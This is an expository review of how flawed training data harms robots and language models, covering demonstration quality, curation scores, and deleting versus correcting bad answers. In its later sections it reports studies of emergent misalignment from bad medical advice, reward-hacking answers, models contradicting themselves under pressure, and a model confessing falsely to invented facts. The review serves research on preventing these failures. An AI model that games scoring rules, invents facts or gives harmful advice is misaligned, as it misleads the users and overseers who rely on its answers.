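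OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, provide a partial check. The small reasoning version of GPT-5 answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, leaving about half unanswered. Its predecessor, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly. The newer model gave far fewer wrong answers and only slightly fewer correct ones, although here too OpenAI did not isolate the cause.

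When OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to confess after breaking a rule, false confessions were more common than missed ones in tests for invented facts. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news report on the experiment, gives the results of five such tests. The model invented something and admitted it in 39.2 per cent of cases, and failed to admit it in 2.9 per cent. In another 11 per cent it confessed to inventing something when it had not, so about one confession in five was false. A model also cannot confess to an error that it does not recognise, such as a wrong closing time for a pharmacy that it has learned as a fact.

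## Flawed demonstrations and instructions for robots and navigating agents

People often teach a robot arm by operating it remotely while a computer records the camera images, the arm's position and the operator's commands. The robot uses these recordings to learn a policy, a rule for choosing its next movement based on what it observes. Researchers can measure how much flawed demonstrations hurt performance by counting how often the robot completes the task.

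### Operators of differing skill

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, collected demonstrations from two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators. Each operator demonstrated each task 50 times, and the less skilled groups took longer to finish. In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. The researchers trained one policy that used only the current observation and another that also used earlier ones.

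| Operators | Demonstrations | Success without memory | Success with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Adequate | 100 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Experienced | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Experienced and inexperienced | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Experienced and adequate | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| One experienced operator, collected separately | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |

The effect of poor demonstrations can depend on the policy trained on them. Adding the inexperienced operators' demonstrations to those of the experienced operators lowered success by 12 points for the policy without memory but raised it by 7 points for the policy with memory.

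Mandlekar and colleagues point out that people do not act only on what they can see at that moment. With the robot arm in the same place, an operator who has just missed the nut may back away, while one approaching it for the first time moves towards it. A policy without memory cannot tell these situations apart, which may explain why it copes worse with clumsy demonstrations than a policy with memory does.

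Extra demonstrations from a skilled operator still helped more than those from an unskilled operator. All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tested each policy many times during training and reported its best result. Developers can seldom do that with a real robot, and choosing a version of the policy by the usual methods lowered success by 10 to 100 per cent.

### When a demonstration is too fluent

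Skilled operators can also leave out something the robot needs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Demo Makes Poor Teacher*, compared two ways of demonstrating six tasks on a real two-armed robot. In the fluent demonstrations, operators worked as efficiently as they could. In the deliberate ones, they moved normally until the objects were almost touching, then slowed and made small corrections. Sometimes they approached slightly off-centre and recovered.

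The researchers collected 100 demonstrations of each kind for each task and tested every trained policy 15 times per task. The easy tasks involved stacking, and the hard ones were putting a coin into a safe and opening a lock.

| Training data | Easy tasks | Middle tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 90.0% | 40.0% | 3.3% | 44.4% |
| Fluent, with extra weight on key moments | 90.0% | 46.7% | 10.0% | 48.9% |
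| Deliberate | 93.3% | 56.7% | 20.0% | 56.7% |

On the hard tasks, the robot succeeded in 1 of 30 attempts after fluent demonstrations and 6 of 30 after deliberate ones. Over all six tasks, it succeeded in 40 of 90 attempts after fluent demonstrations and 51 of 90 after deliberate ones. If the two kinds of demonstration were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten. However, a different policy, π0.5, showed the same pattern, with success on the hard tasks rising from 10.0 per cent after fluent demonstrations to 36.7 per cent after deliberate ones.

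Part of the explanation is that the training loss gives every recorded moment the same weight. If a robot spends a share α of a demonstration aligning the objects and the rest carrying them, then

loss = (1 − α) × carrying loss + α × alignment loss

In the fluent demonstrations of putting a cap on a pen, α was about 0.1, so carrying had nine times the weight of alignment. But the robot can easily correct a small error while carrying the cap, whereas the same error at the pen's tip can make the cap jam. In the deliberate demonstrations, α was about 0.5, so carrying and alignment counted equally.

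Liu and colleagues made the key moments in the fluent recordings count more, to test whether weight alone explained the difference. This raised the effective number of alignment images per demonstration from 22 to 88, close to the 95 in the deliberate ones. The robot still did worse than after deliberate demonstrations, and the researchers concluded that it mainly lacked examples of recovering from a bad position. The extra weight added four successes and deliberate demonstrations added another seven, so the experiment only roughly shows how much each factor matters.

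A fluent demonstration contains every step of a task but doesn't show how to recover from errors. A robot's small errors can compound until, for example, a cap is three millimetres too far to the left, and the operator never showed what to do in that situation. This omission is systematic because skilled operators rarely need to make such corrections.

This may also be why Mandlekar and colleagues' policy with memory benefited from demonstrations by inexperienced operators, who presumably missed more often and had to try again. The researchers did not test this explanation.

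Liu and colleagues also trained the policy to predict how the scene would change over the next few moments, which raised success to 54.4 per cent with fluent demonstrations and 62.2 per cent with deliberate ones. Better training can therefore make up for some of what the operators left out, but the deliberate demonstrations still helped.

### Mistakes in written directions

A single wrong word can cause a robot that follows written directions to fail. In *Mind the Error! Detection and Localization of Instruction Errors in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Taioli, Rosa and colleagues (2024) put errors into directions for a simulated robot moving through buildings. They used an already trained navigation system without changing it, so their experiment tests the effect of errors during use, not during training.

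A program inserted errors into the navigation instructions to imitate human confusion and faulty memory. It replaced directions with their opposites, such as "right" with "left", objects with others often found in the same room, such as a chair with a sofa, and rooms with others that are often next door. Because the errors came from a program, the results do not show how often people make such mistakes.

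| Error | Errors per instruction | Relative fall in success | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 1 | 18.6% | 0.58 |
| Room | 1 | 6.7% | 0.80 |
| Object | 1 | 8.5% | 0.74 |
| Room and object | 2 | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Direction, room and object | 3 | 30.6% | 0.94 |

A relative fall of 18.6 per cent would reduce a success rate of 60 per cent to about 49 per cent. The detection score measures the performance of a separate program that Taioli and colleagues trained to recognise faulty instructions. It is the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen faulty instruction as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

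Wrong directions were the most harmful single error and the hardest to detect. The program compares the instruction with the images that the robot collects on its way. If the instruction mentions a sofa but the room has only a chair, the images conflict with the instruction. But a robot wrongly told to turn left can usually do so, and the images might not conflict with the instruction until a later landmark fails to appear.

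When Taioli and colleagues ran the program on the original instructions, it flagged 25 of 1,839 cases, and eight of those contained errors. In a second collection, it flagged 118 of 3,669 cases, and ten of those contained errors. They inspected only the flagged cases, so both collections may contain more errors, particularly wrong directions.

These experiments cannot show what would happen if a robot were trained on faulty directions. Occasional confusion of left and right might largely cancel out across many training examples, but a robot following one set of directions has no other examples to correct the mistake. *I2EDL* (2024) describes a follow-up system that looks for errors during the journey and asks the user about the doubtful part of the instruction. Such a system needs an accurate error detector, because constant questions would annoy the user.

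### Cleaning demonstrations from a large community

Collecting demonstrations from the public produces more data but also more faulty recordings. *AXIS* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2026) describes a system that lets people operate a simulated robot arm in a web browser, using a keyboard, mouse or gamepad. More than 70,000 people have contributed, and the collection contains 50,129 demonstrations of 207 tasks.

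AXIS rejects recordings with missing data, invalid numbers or physically implausible jumps. It also rechecks whether the task succeeded, because the browser's label can be wrong. It then deletes stretches in which the arm hardly moves, smooths the remaining motion and converts it to 20 samples per second.

The smoothing and conversion reduced jerk, the rate at which the arm's acceleration changes, by 81 per cent. But they also reduced the share of demonstrations that succeeded on replay from 100 to 86.2 per cent.

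Some of these failures could be hard to spot in the training videos. AXIS makes the videos by placing the robot and objects in their recorded positions at each moment, without simulating the physics again. A video could therefore show the robot completing a task even if the smoothed movements would no longer complete it.

Zhao and colleagues treat pauses as human hesitation and list abrupt corrections among the faults that smoothing reduces. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that some corrections are worth keeping in tasks that require precision. Deleting pauses may do less harm, since a careful operator can move slowly without stopping.

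Training π0.5 on AXIS data before its final training raised its success rate on an outside test from 83.9 to 88.8 per cent. Zhao and colleagues did not compare this with training on the raw recordings, so it is unclear whether cleaning the recordings helped.

### Scores for choosing demonstrations

Other methods try to choose the most useful demonstrations from successful recordings. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) does this using the robot's own attempts. Its method, Demo-SCORE, first trains a policy on all the demonstrations and lets it try the task. It then trains a classifier on these attempts to estimate the chance of success from the robot's position at each moment. It averages these estimates over each human demonstration and discards those with low averages.

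All the human demonstrations in these experiments succeeded, so Demo-SCORE removes methods that work for a person but not reliably for the robot. For instance, an operator might pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, where it can slip from the robot's grip. This resembles impossible content, because whether an example is good depends on what the learner can do.

In a simulated task with a square nut, Demo-SCORE raised the average success rate from 79.9 to 94.4 per cent. Across four tasks on a real robot, the gains ranged from 15 to 40 percentage points. On a harder task, filling a cup with jellybeans, complete success rose from zero to 20 per cent. The method still reached 92 per cent on the square-nut task when the robot made only ten attempts at each of several stages of training, fewer than 100 in total.

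Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, proposed DemInf, which needs no attempts by the robot. It scores each demonstration by its contribution to the mutual information between situations S and actions A:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) measures how varied the actions are overall, and H(A | S) measures how unpredictable they are once the situation is known. If an object is equally likely to be on the left or the right and operators always reach towards it, the mutual information is 1 bit. If they reach the wrong way 20 per cent of the time, it falls to 0.28 bits. If they always reach left, it is zero, because their action doesn't depend on where the object is.

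Choosing demonstrations with DemInf improved results by 5 to 10 per cent on RoboMimic, the set of tasks that Mandlekar and colleagues introduced. DemInf's scores also largely agreed with those of human experts.

Hejna and colleagues note that an operator's actions look unpredictable if the operator can see something the robot cannot. In the earlier example, a courier pays only for orders that are not prepaid. Discarding the recordings of one kind of visit would make the remaining ones more predictable, but the robot would then either always pay or never pay, because it would still lack the message about the order.

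*CUPID* (2025) scores demonstrations with influence functions, which estimate how a trained policy would change if one example had more or less weight. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) found that a simple use of influence functions gave noisy scores and tended to select redundant examples, leaving many situations uncovered. It therefore scores each recorded action by its greatest influence on any one test example, instead of its average influence on all of them.

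The choice between averaging influence and taking the maximum matters for rare situations. Suppose one recorded action improves a single test example out of 100 by 10 units and does nothing for the rest, while another improves all of them by 0.5. The first has an average influence of 0.1, so averaging favours the second. Taking the maximum favours the first, but only if the test examples include the rare situation.

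### When smooth movements are wrong

Smoothness is an easier score to compute because it requires only the recorded motion. *Learning from the Best* (2026) used a smoothness measure from rehabilitation medicine to select 50 of 300 demonstrations of the Transport task, and reports a 16 per cent higher success rate. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranks demonstrations by the frequencies in their motion, which reveal the inefficient control typical of beginners. This ranking also improved results, although the paper does not claim that the score captures every aspect of a good demonstration.

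*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) tested seven scores on demonstrations with known defects. In a simple simulation, a robot had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal. Bedi damaged 40 per cent of the demonstrations and compared policies trained on equal numbers of examples.

The damage included shaking, detours and recordings that stopped early. Training on the mixture gave a success rate of 55.3 per cent, compared with 72.0 per cent for clean demonstrations alone. Choosing the smoothest demonstrations raised the rate to 70.0 per cent.

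In a second test, the damaged demonstrations showed the gripper opening too early and dropping the object. Success fell from 62.7 per cent with clean demonstrations to 36.0 per cent with a mixture of clean and damaged ones. Choosing the smoothest demonstrations lowered it further, to 27.3 per cent. The arm moved smoothly even as it dropped the object, and the smoothness score ranked a damaged demonstration above a clean one about three times in four.

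The best score in this test compared the positions in each demonstration with those in the most similar demonstrations, and raised success to 48.0 per cent. Another score detected the damaged demonstrations nearly as well, but the resulting policy succeeded only 37.3 per cent of the time. How accurately a score detects bad demonstrations is therefore not enough to predict how well a robot will learn from the remaining ones.

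Bedi's explanation fits the distinction between random and systematic error, since shaking tends to average out while the early release is the same wrong action every time. However, he used one simulated task and trained each policy only three times. The results for shaky demonstrations varied widely between runs, as did the extra harm from choosing smooth demonstrations in the second test. He also chose the early release partly because it would be hard to detect with scores based on movement alone.

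### How a filter can remove recoveries

Many of these scores can penalise a demonstration for showing how to recover from a mistake. Demo-SCORE gives a position a low estimate if the robot usually fails after reaching it, but a person who recovers from a mistake has to pass through such positions.

Suppose an operator spends 30 per cent of a demonstration with the pen cap out of line, where the estimated chance of success is 0.2, and the rest in positions where it is 0.9. The average is 0.69. If the cut-off is 0.75, Demo-SCORE discards the demonstration, although it shows the recovery that the robot needs to learn. A version that deletes only the low-scoring parts would keep the easy movements and remove the recovery.

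Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reduce the range of situations a robot can handle. They recommend it for the last stage of training, after the robot has learned from a broader collection. They did not report how many recoveries the method removed, so the size of this problem is unknown.

Smoothness scores have a similar weakness because a sudden correction makes the motion less smooth. A score that compares each demonstration with its neighbours can also penalise a recovery for being unusual. DemInf's effect on recoveries is harder to predict, since a recovery that operators always perform in the same way might score well. A developer could test whether a filter removes too much by starting the trained robot from slightly wrong positions and measuring how often it recovers.

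### Learning from failures instead of discarding them

A developer can also keep the poor demonstrations and tell the learner which are better. Brown and colleagues took this approach in 2019, using rankings to infer a reward function. The learner can apply the Boltzmann model described earlier to whole demonstrations instead of single choices, and look for a reward function that makes the rankings likely.

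Suppose one operator puts the cap on the pen at once, a second misses and then corrects the mistake, and a third drops the cap. If people rank the demonstrations in that order, the second counts as worse than the first but is still evidence that correcting a mistake is better than dropping the cap. An agent that then practises to increase its reward may outperform all the demonstrators.

This approach requires people to rank the demonstrations and the robot to do extra practice. Chen and colleagues add that human judgments of quality do not always match what a robot can do. Rankings also cannot reveal a step that every demonstrator left out.

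Grollman and Billard (2011) used failed attempts to guide a robot's search for a solution instead of having it copy them. But recorded failures can be hard to use if the robot gets no further practice. Mandlekar and colleagues had one operator move a drink can from each of 100 starting positions twice, once placing it in the correct bin and once throwing it outside. A policy that simply imitated all 200 demonstrations succeeded 64.0 per cent of the time, or 70.0 per cent when it had memory.

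The researchers also tested methods that use rewards in the recordings to separate good actions from bad ones. Two of these succeeded only 44.7 and 6.0 per cent of the time, although both had done worse than imitation on ordinary human demonstrations of the same task too. A third method, which combined rewards with memory, succeeded 75.3 per cent of the time. The reward recorded only whether the can ended up in the bin, so the methods still had to infer which movements had caused the failure.

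## Deleting or correcting flawed examples for language models

A developer who finds bad answers in a training set can delete them or write better ones. Correcting a robot demonstration usually means performing the task again, but a language model can rewrite thousands of written answers with little human effort. Deletion is simpler and cannot introduce new mistakes, but it may leave the model without better answers to learn from.

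### A direct comparison

Epifano compared deleting flawed examples with correcting them, using the bad medical advice with which Turner and colleagues had produced emergent misalignment. He mixed 6,849 bad medical answers with the same number of ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public collection of chat data. He then picked a quarter of the bad answers (1,712) at random and made three versions of the training set. One kept these answers, another left them out, and the third replaced each with a new answer to the same question. A language model wrote the replacements, with instructions to give accurate and safe advice in the same format and tone, within 25 per cent of the original length.

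Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each version three times, varying the random starting point and the order of the data. He asked each model the 56 questions released by Betley and colleagues, 20 times each, and another language model judged the answers. The misalignment rate, the share of coherent answers judged misaligned, was 28.5 per cent without any repair.

| Share of bad answers treated | Misalignment rate after deletion | Misalignment rate after correction |
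|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Correcting a quarter of the bad answers beat deleting them by 7.3 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 13.2). Correcting half beat deleting half by 12.3 points (10.0 to 14.5). Correcting 10 per cent also scored higher than deleting 10 per cent, but three runs were too few to establish a difference. Deleting a quarter may have had no effect, since the interval ran from a fall of 5.4 points to a rise of 2.0.

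Correction also improved the medical advice itself. On 200 medical questions that Epifano kept out of training, correcting a quarter of the bad answers raised the average quality score by 17.3 points out of 100, while deleting them raised it by 4.5.

Multiple-choice medical exams did not detect the damage or the repair. The fine-tuned models scored within one point of the original model on the pooled exam questions, although their written advice was far worse.

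### Why deletion can leave the lesson unchanged

Suppose that a share b of the training answers on some topic have a defect, and that a developer finds a fraction f of the defective ones. The share of defective answers that the model then learns from is

after deletion: b(1 − f) / (1 − bf)

after correction: b(1 − f)

If 90 of 100 answers about fetching medicine leave out payment and the developer finds and deletes 45 of them, 45 bad answers and 10 good ones remain. The model would still learn to omit payment 82 per cent of the time. Correcting the 45 instead would leave 45 bad answers and 55 good ones, lowering the figure to 45 per cent.

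If all 100 answers leave out payment, deleting some changes nothing, because every remaining answer has the same defect. Epifano's data was close to this case, since the medical answers he added were all bad. When he deleted a quarter of them, the rest still consistently gave bad advice. Correcting a quarter instead made one medical answer in four right.

Deletion and correction differ much less when the defect is rare. If only 10 of 100 answers omit payment and the developer finds half of those, deletion reduces the share of answers with the omission to 5.3 per cent and correction reduces it to 5 per cent. Epifano's experiment therefore tested deletion where it is weakest. Deletion may work almost as well as correction when mistakes are scattered among mostly correct answers.

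Epifano also gave every version the same number of training steps, so the models went through the smaller sets slightly more than once. By his figures, deleting a quarter of the bad answers reduced the number of times a model trained on a bad answer by only about 14 per cent.

### What the replacement has to contain

Correction changes the wording of an answer as well as its advice, so Epifano tested the wording separately. He had the rewriter rephrase 10 per cent of the bad answers without changing their claims. The misalignment rate was 29.6 per cent, slightly higher than with no repair, though the difference could be due to chance. Replacing the same answers with correct ones from the original dataset gave 25.1 per cent, close to the 24.8 per cent for the rewriter's corrections. The content of the advice seems to matter more than its wording, although with three runs Epifano could not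 rule out small effects.

To test whether correct answers have to address the same questions as the bad ones, Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added 1,712 correct answers to new medical questions. The misalignment rate was 23.1 per cent, about halfway between the rates for deletion and correction. In three further runs, adding these answers again worked better than deletion alone, but the results were too uncertain to confirm a gap between this method and correction.

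He also tried questions about home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. After deletion, adding the answers that users had accepted gave a rate of 26.3 per cent, hardly better than deletion alone. Adding a language model's rewrites of those answers gave 21.8 per cent, though this difference was not clear in the assessments of one of the three judge models. The human answers were not deliberately harmful, so the result suggests that something besides accuracy, perhaps style or completeness, affects how well an example counteracts bad ones. Telling the rewriter to be especially careful and honest made no measurable difference.

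Correction also beat deletion by 5.1 points on a second model, Gemma 4 12B, and by 14.9 points when the bad advice concerned finance. Another test used 605 examples of reward hacking, meaning answers that satisfy a task's scoring rule without doing what the task was for. Deleting a quarter of them left the average hacking score at about 63 out of 100, while replacing them with honest answers lowered it by 21 points, just short of the threshold Epifano had set in advance for a clear result.

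Correct answers can also repair a model that has already learned from bad ones. Epifano trained the models with a misalignment rate of 28.5 per cent for another 107 steps. Corrected answers to the original medical questions brought the rate down to 2.4 per cent, correct answers to other medical questions to 2.5 per cent, and general chat to 14.9 per cent. A developer repairing a model this way would need to know the subject of the bad answers but would not have to find them.

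Such a repair may be incomplete, because Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment can return when a question contains cues from the bad training data, and Epifano did not test for this. Most of his experiments also trained only a small add-on to the model, and all of them used judge models to score the answers. Correcting a quarter of the bad answers still beat deleting them when two other judge models did the scoring, so that result is unlikely to depend on the biases of one judge.

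The biggest difference from ordinary practice is that Epifano knew which answers were bad, because they came in a separate file, whereas a developer usually has to find them first.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

Attribution methods estimate which training examples caused a given behaviour. Many use influence functions, as do some of the scores for robot demonstrations. In principle, a developer could observe bad behaviour, find the examples responsible and remove them.

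In 2026, Rosser and Lee tested data filtering on OLMo 3, an open language model, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They looked at broad habits the model had acquired in fine-tuning, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of a question, and telling people that their feelings are valid. According to Epifano's summary, Rosser and Lee removed the 10 or 25 per cent of documents that several attribution methods ranked highest, and for six of seven behaviours this worked no better than removing documents at random.

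They suggest that fine-tuning elicits these behaviours instead of teaching them. If a model has already learned from earlier text how to present both sides, a few examples may be enough to bring the habit out, and the remaining documents would still do so. The same attribution methods did remove emergent misalignment when applied to a mixture of risky financial advice and UltraChat conversations. The harmful examples in that mixture were a distinct set, whereas examples of a common habit can occur throughout a collection.

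Jaburi and colleagues (2025) had better results with the bad medical advice. According to Epifano, removing the answers their method ranked most influential reduced misalignment, but only about as much as removing the answers an ordinary safety classifier flagged. The rankings also transferred poorly between models of different sizes.

Epifano's own attempt at attribution failed. He estimated how much removing groups of 685 examples would change the model's tendency to give misaligned answers, then compared the estimates with the results of retraining. The correlation was 0.87 on the ten groups he used to develop the method, but −0.05, no better than guessing, on 20 new random groups.

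However, the second test was difficult for any method to pass. Half the full training set was bad, so about 95 per cent of random groups of 685 examples would contain between 317 and 368 bad ones. Removing one group should therefore have much the same effect as removing another. Even the true labels, which identified every bad answer, had a correlation of only 0.04.

Epifano corrected the 685 examples that his attribution method ranked highest and, separately, the 685 that a language model rated most harmful after reading them. Correcting the language model's choices reduced the misalignment rate to 22.3 per cent, compared with 25.1 per cent for the attribution method's choices. All but one of the language model's choices were bad answers, while 159 of the attribution method's were harmless. Attribution took almost 12 hours on a high-end graphics processor, while the language model's ratings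 cost a few dollars.

Reading the examples worked well here because the advice was plainly harmful. Attribution could still be useful for examples that look harmless, but Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Influence* that methods based on a single test answer can favour training examples with similar wording over those with similar meaning. For an answer that leaves out payment, such a method might select other answers about shops, including some that mention payment.

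Neither kind of selection can find an example that nobody wrote. Attribution can at most identify the answers that taught the model to skip a step, and deleting those answers does not show the model the missing step. Epifano also cites preliminary results from Engels and Nanda (2026) on a version of Google's Gemini. For two of three unwanted traits, dropping a small set of prompts had almost no effect, but replacing the answers to those prompts with another model's answers removed the trait.

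### Predicting harm before training

Attribution requires a trained model that already behaves badly. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen and colleagues instead tried to predict failures from the dataset alone. Their system combines the language model's ratings of the data, described earlier, with how often each kind of failure appeared in earlier training runs and how often the model shows it before training.

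They tested the system on five models and on datasets not used to develop it. Given one case in which the failure appeared and another in which it did not, the system rated the failure as more likely in the first case about 80 per cent of the time. The best language model forecasting from a simple prompt scored 65 per cent, and random guessing would score 50 per cent. When half of the cases were failures, the system classified about 70 per cent of cases correctly, so it would still miss many harmful datasets or reject many sound ones.

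Chen and colleagues then used the forecasts to choose individual examples for deletion. They tested this on a mixture of 500 harmless and 500 harmful examples, where the harmful ones were flattering business advice and deliberately poor coding answers. A classifier identified the harmful examples more accurately when it received the forecasts, which helped it detect some of the poor coding answers.

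Results on real training data were less clear. Chen and colleagues filtered 1,000 UltraChat examples that had already passed OpenAI's check for harmful content, then fine-tuned four models on what was left. On multiple-choice questions, misalignment increased least with forecast-based filtering for all four models, though the ordinary classifier tied with it on one. Deleting a random half of the data gave the worst result for three models.

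Deleting half of the examples is a poor comparison for a filter that removes a different number. Compared with random deletion of the same number, the filter had mixed results. In automated conversations with GPT-4.1, measured misalignment rose by 0.09 with forecast-based filtering and by 0.13 without filtering, but the margins of error overlapped. It is therefore uncertain whether the filter removed the right examples.

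The system looks for patterns that would push a model towards misbehaviour. An unusual but valid answer could resemble such a pattern, and the experiments did not measure how often the filter removed valid answers. Deleting examples also cannot add missing content, even if the forecast that a dataset will cause harm is correct.

### Diluting bad answers with good ones

A developer who cannot find the bad answers might add more good ones without removing any, which keeps rare but valid examples. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to have cleaner data. They added bad medical answers to a fixed amount of general instruction data, in mixtures where the bad answers made up between 1 and 50 per cent of the total. They fine-tuned four open models on each mixture.

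To measure dishonesty, they first asked a model a neutral question to find out what it treated as true. They then pressured it to say something else and counted how often it contradicted its earlier answer. Dishonesty fell as the share of bad answers fell, but with 1 per cent bad answers it was still higher than in the original models, by about 30 percentage points for Qwen3-235B and 24 for Seed-OSS-36B.

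Liu and colleagues conclude that even very small amounts of bad data can cause substantial dishonesty. However, they compare each fine-tuned model with the original model, so their figures include any effect of the general instruction data. If fine-tuning on that data alone also made the models more likely to give in to pressure, the 1 per cent of bad answers might explain little of the increase. A comparison with a model fine-tuned only on the general data would isolate the effect of the bad answers.

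The result also appears to conflict with Ouyang and colleagues, who saw no harmful replies to unrelated questions once at least half of the training answers were correct. But the two studies measured different things, and a model that answers open questions harmlessly may still contradict itself under pressure. A developer therefore cannot assume that a level of bad data found safe on one test will be safe on another.

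*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared four methods of preventing emergent misalignment and found that only two greatly reduced it. One mixed safe examples into the training data, and the other penalised the model for moving too far from its original predictions. With both methods, the models learned some of their intended tasks less well.

Later studies reach different conclusions about whether mixing in harmless data prevents the problem. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* investigated the disagreement using two sizes of Qwen 2.5. It found that no single property of the added data explained the different results, and that much of the difference came from the tests. Lengthening the test questions substantially changed the measured misalignment, so some apparent successes of dilution may depend on which questions researchers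 asked.

Diluting flawed examples with general data does little to fix an omission. Suppose 100 answers about pharmacies all leave out payment, and a developer adds 9,900 good answers about other subjects. Only 1 per cent of the collection is defective, but every answer about pharmacies still omits payment. The added answers would help only if they taught the model about paying in shops generally and the model applied that knowledge to pharmacies.

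### Reversing a wrong preference label

Developers also train language models on preferences. A person compares two answers and marks the better one, and the model learns to make answers like it more probable. The mark is a label rather than an example to imitate, but it can be wrong in the same way, and correcting it only requires reversing the choice.

The open model OLMo 2 learned to comply with certain harmful requests that it had previously refused. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, traced this behaviour to particular preference pairs by comparing the model's internal activity on those pairs with its activity on test prompts. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a page on the same project, reports that removing the pairs and retraining significantly reduced the behaviour. According to Epifano, reversing the labels worked better than removing the pairs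 at the largest of three sizes of intervention, but not at the two smaller ones.

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, compared deletion with correction on HH-RLHF, a collection of about 160,000 preference pairs that Anthropic gathered from human raters. For each pair i, they found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. They showed a language model one of these neighbours, j, as an example, and measured how it changed the probability of the human's recorded choice, y:

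change = log P(y | pair i, with neighbour j as an example) − log P(y | pair i alone)

A large negative value means the neighbour makes the recorded choice look wrong. An extreme positive value is also suspicious, because it usually means the model rated the recorded choice very unlikely before seeing any examples. Song and colleagues flagged 8,500 pairs with extreme average changes in either direction, compared with their neighbours. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicted it most and identified 3,873 faulty records.

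They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on four versions of the collection. Accuracy in the table is the share of test pairs on which the trained model favoured the answer labelled better. The last column covers 142 test pairs whose labels Song and colleagues had reversed after Gemini judged them to be the wrong way round.

| Training set | Accuracy, full test set | Accuracy, 142 reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
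| Uncleaned | 68.45% | 69.01% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 68.76% | 71.83% |
| Confirmed errors repaired | 68.96% | 70.42% |
| All flagged pairs deleted, without Gemini's judgment | 68.79% | 72.54% |

Repair gave the best result on the full test set, but it beat the uncleaned data by only about half a percentage point, or 44 of 8,535 pairs. On the reversed pairs, the largest gain was five pairs. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the order of the three cleaned versions could easily change in another run. To check whether the results were due to chance, Song and colleagues repeated the last fifth of training five times. Repair beat no cleaning on the reversed pairs every time, by an average of 3.6 points.

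The gain may be small partly because the cleaning reached so few of the errors. Gemini flagged 14.9 per cent of a random sample of pairs as flawed. At that rate, it would flag about 24,000 pairs in the whole collection, and the cleaning dealt with roughly a sixth of them.

Deleting every flagged pair saved the cost of Gemini's judgments but removed 4,969 pairs that Gemini had found consistent. Song and colleagues also protected unusual prompts from deletion with this score:

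uniqueness = 1 − (number of prompts that have this one among their 15 nearest) / 15

They never deleted a prompt with a score above 0.9, meaning that it was among the nearest neighbours of at most one other prompt. This rule protected the most isolated 1.5 per cent of prompts, and only 39 confirmed errors stayed in the collection because of it.

The uniqueness score protects rare questions but not rare answers to common questions. Suppose that raters compare many pairs of answers about collecting a prescription, and nearly all of them prefer the shorter answer, which omits payment. The few labels that favour the complete answer would contradict neighbouring examples, so the method could flag them as errors. A second model might identify these labels as correct, but deleting them without that check would make the majority's mistake worse.

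Reversing a label also cannot add a step that both answers leave out, such as payment, because the rater can choose only between those two answers.

### Keeping a mistake without copying it

Developers who train agents have another option, because an agent's recordings consist of many separate steps. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi's SeerRay Team, describes how the company prepared data for an agent that operates phone apps by tapping, swiping and typing. A commercial agent from another developer made many of the recordings, which contained failures and pointless repetition.

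The team first filters whole recordings. A language model divides each request into smaller tasks, such as opening a shopping app, searching for an item and adding it to the basket. A model that can read screenshots then checks each step, and the team keeps the recording only if every smaller task is complete. On 320 recordings, the results of this check matched human reviewers' judgements 94 per cent of the time.

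The team then looks for repeated actions in the remaining recordings. If the agent taps a button three times because a page has not loaded, training on each tap would teach the model to keep tapping, but deleting the taps would remove the context that explains the next step. The team therefore keeps the repeated taps in the model's input history but does not train the model to reproduce them. If the agent then goes back and tries another route, the model learns that recovery in the context of the failed taps. Some robot filters, by contrast, can discard a demonstration because it shows a recovery.

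Failed recordings can also provide corrections. An annotator replays a failure, finds the first important mistake, and supplies the right action and a reason. Later mistakes often follow from the first, so the annotator does not correct them all. A stronger model also scores the agent's actions during new attempts and takes over after several poor ones, which produces examples of recovering from a bad situation and returning to the task.

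The finished agent completed 72.0 per cent of tasks in the company's own test on real phones and 78.9 per cent in AndroidWorld, a public test. These results reflect the whole system, including two stages of reinforcement learning, so they do not isolate the effect of cleaning.

Keeping only completed tasks could remove valid examples in which the agent was right to stop, such as when a payment needed the user's approval. The team covers such cases separately, with about 5,000 examples of 14 kinds of interruption. The filter can also miss a skipped step if the request didn't mention it. If somebody asks the agent to order a medicine without mentioning a dose check, the list of smaller tasks may not include that check, and a recording without it would pass.

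### Steps that the rewriter also leaves out

Of these repairs, writing a new answer has the best chance of restoring what was omitted. If the rewriter has learned that customers have to pay, it can add payment even if none of the original writers mentioned it. However, Epifano's experiment did not test this, because it used deliberately bad medical answers written by language models, and GPT-4o had produced a correct version of each at the same time. A language model could therefore be expected to recognise the mistakes.

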